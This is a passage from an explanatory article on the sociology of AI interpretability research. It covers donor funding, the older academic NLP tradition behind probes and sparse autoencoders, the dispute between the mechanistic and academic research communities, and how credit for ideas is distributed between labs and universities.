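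None of this means that Anthropic controls what outsiders study. Donors to MATS don't choose its fellows' experiments, and the same community of donors has supported some of the labs' harshest critics. But donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI influence the field more generally, by funding research that they expect to reduce those risks, and Anthropic's founders have similar worries. Researchers who want to study how a model represents grammar usually have to find funding elsewhere.

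Depending on one set of donors is also risky. In 2024, before Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse engineering, Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that some of the generous funding could disappear if people concerned with AI safety lost faith in interpretability. If donors judge the field's prospects by what lab researchers think, outside work could lose funding when those researchers change their minds, even if no outside researcher agrees with them.

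### The older academic tradition

University researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were analysing the internals of neural language models by 2016. They founded a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the main conference in their field added an interpretability track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to this tradition, argue that the newer community moved into language models without engaging with the people already studying them.

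The split began with a reasonable distinction. In 2020, most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" that year to distinguish the study of circuits from this work. Studying circuits was new in computer vision, but when Olah's colleagues turned to language in 2021, academics in that field had already been studying individual neurons, attention heads and the geometry of representations for years.

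Sparse coding is one precedent, since academics already knew the basic method when Anthropic and Cunningham's group published their results on language models in 2023. In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to make the dimensions of word vectors easier to interpret. They studied fixed vectors for single words, whereas the 2023 papers studied activations that change with context. The later papers also had a theory, superposition, that predicted many more features than dimensions.

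Another precedent is a mistake in the use of probes. Academics often study a model by training a probe to detect a property such as a word's part of speech. Studies from 2018 and 2019 showed that, without proper controls, a probe could appear to get more information from random vectors than from trained ones. The University of Bristol's 2025 comparison of SAEs on trained and random models largely repeats this lesson, though Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023.

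Saphra and Wiegreffe answer much of their own complaint. They credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, and say its energy should not be taken for granted. They also accept that it made discoveries. Academics had described what single attention heads do, but in 2022 Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a pattern, which academics also found exciting. Given "ABABA", the first head marks each token with the token before it, and the second uses those marks to find what followed "A" last time.

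Neither community knew the other well. Many academics did not know about the forums and chat servers where the newcomers wrote, and the newcomers may have mistaken the academics' absence for a lack of interest. This explains the missing citations but only partly excuses them, because the academic papers were public and easy to search. The objection is strong on credit and experimental controls, but weaker where the newer work showed that an old method revealed something new in a much larger model.

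The dispute also suggests that the most important boundary may be between the two research communities rather than between the labs and everyone else. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community based on the lead authors' networks and backgrounds. By that standard, a MATS fellow has more in common with an Anthropic researcher than with many professors who study language models. Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, said in 2024 that "mechanistic" seemed to be mainly about the authors' social network.

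The older tradition included industry work as well as academic work. In 2017, OpenAI produced one of the tradition's best-known early results, a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. Since then the two communities have grown closer. Academics increasingly call their own work "mechanistic", partly because the word attracts students and funders, and they often speak at the newer community's meetings.

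### Do famous labs get credit for other people's ideas?

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists tend to get more credit than obscure ones for similar work, which he called the Matthew effect. It could easily occur in interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to the field often start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. Anthropic's first papers on transformers date from 2021, so a student who starts there will naturally assume that many older ideas came from Anthropic.

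Anthropic's workspace paper cites earlier research for two findings that readers who know only the paper's summary could easily credit to Anthropic. It names a study by Li and colleagues as the closest to its approach. Li's group used the logit lens to read the intermediate step of a two-step question, then changed that step to redirect the answer. The paper also cites Wendler and colleagues for finding English intermediate words when a model processes other languages.

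But the mistakes don't all favour labs. When Nanda's guide dated activation patching to 2022 instead of 2020, it credited another academic paper. Anthropic's recruitment page for fellows makes the opposite mistake from the one fame would predict. It says fellows introduced the method of tracing a model's thoughts with attribution graphs and made it public. Anthropic's own staff had introduced the graphs, and the fellows built the public library.

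Institutions have their own reasons to claim work. MATS says that its fellows helped to develop SAEs for interpretability, activation engineering and emergent misalignment. This is true because MATS says only that they helped, but Conjecture, EleutherAI, Truthful AI and several universities could say the same about one or more of them. Fame probably shifts some credit towards the labs, but nobody has measured how much. An experiment could test this by showing researchers the same unfamiliar result under either a lab's name or a university's, then asking them some months later whose idea it was.
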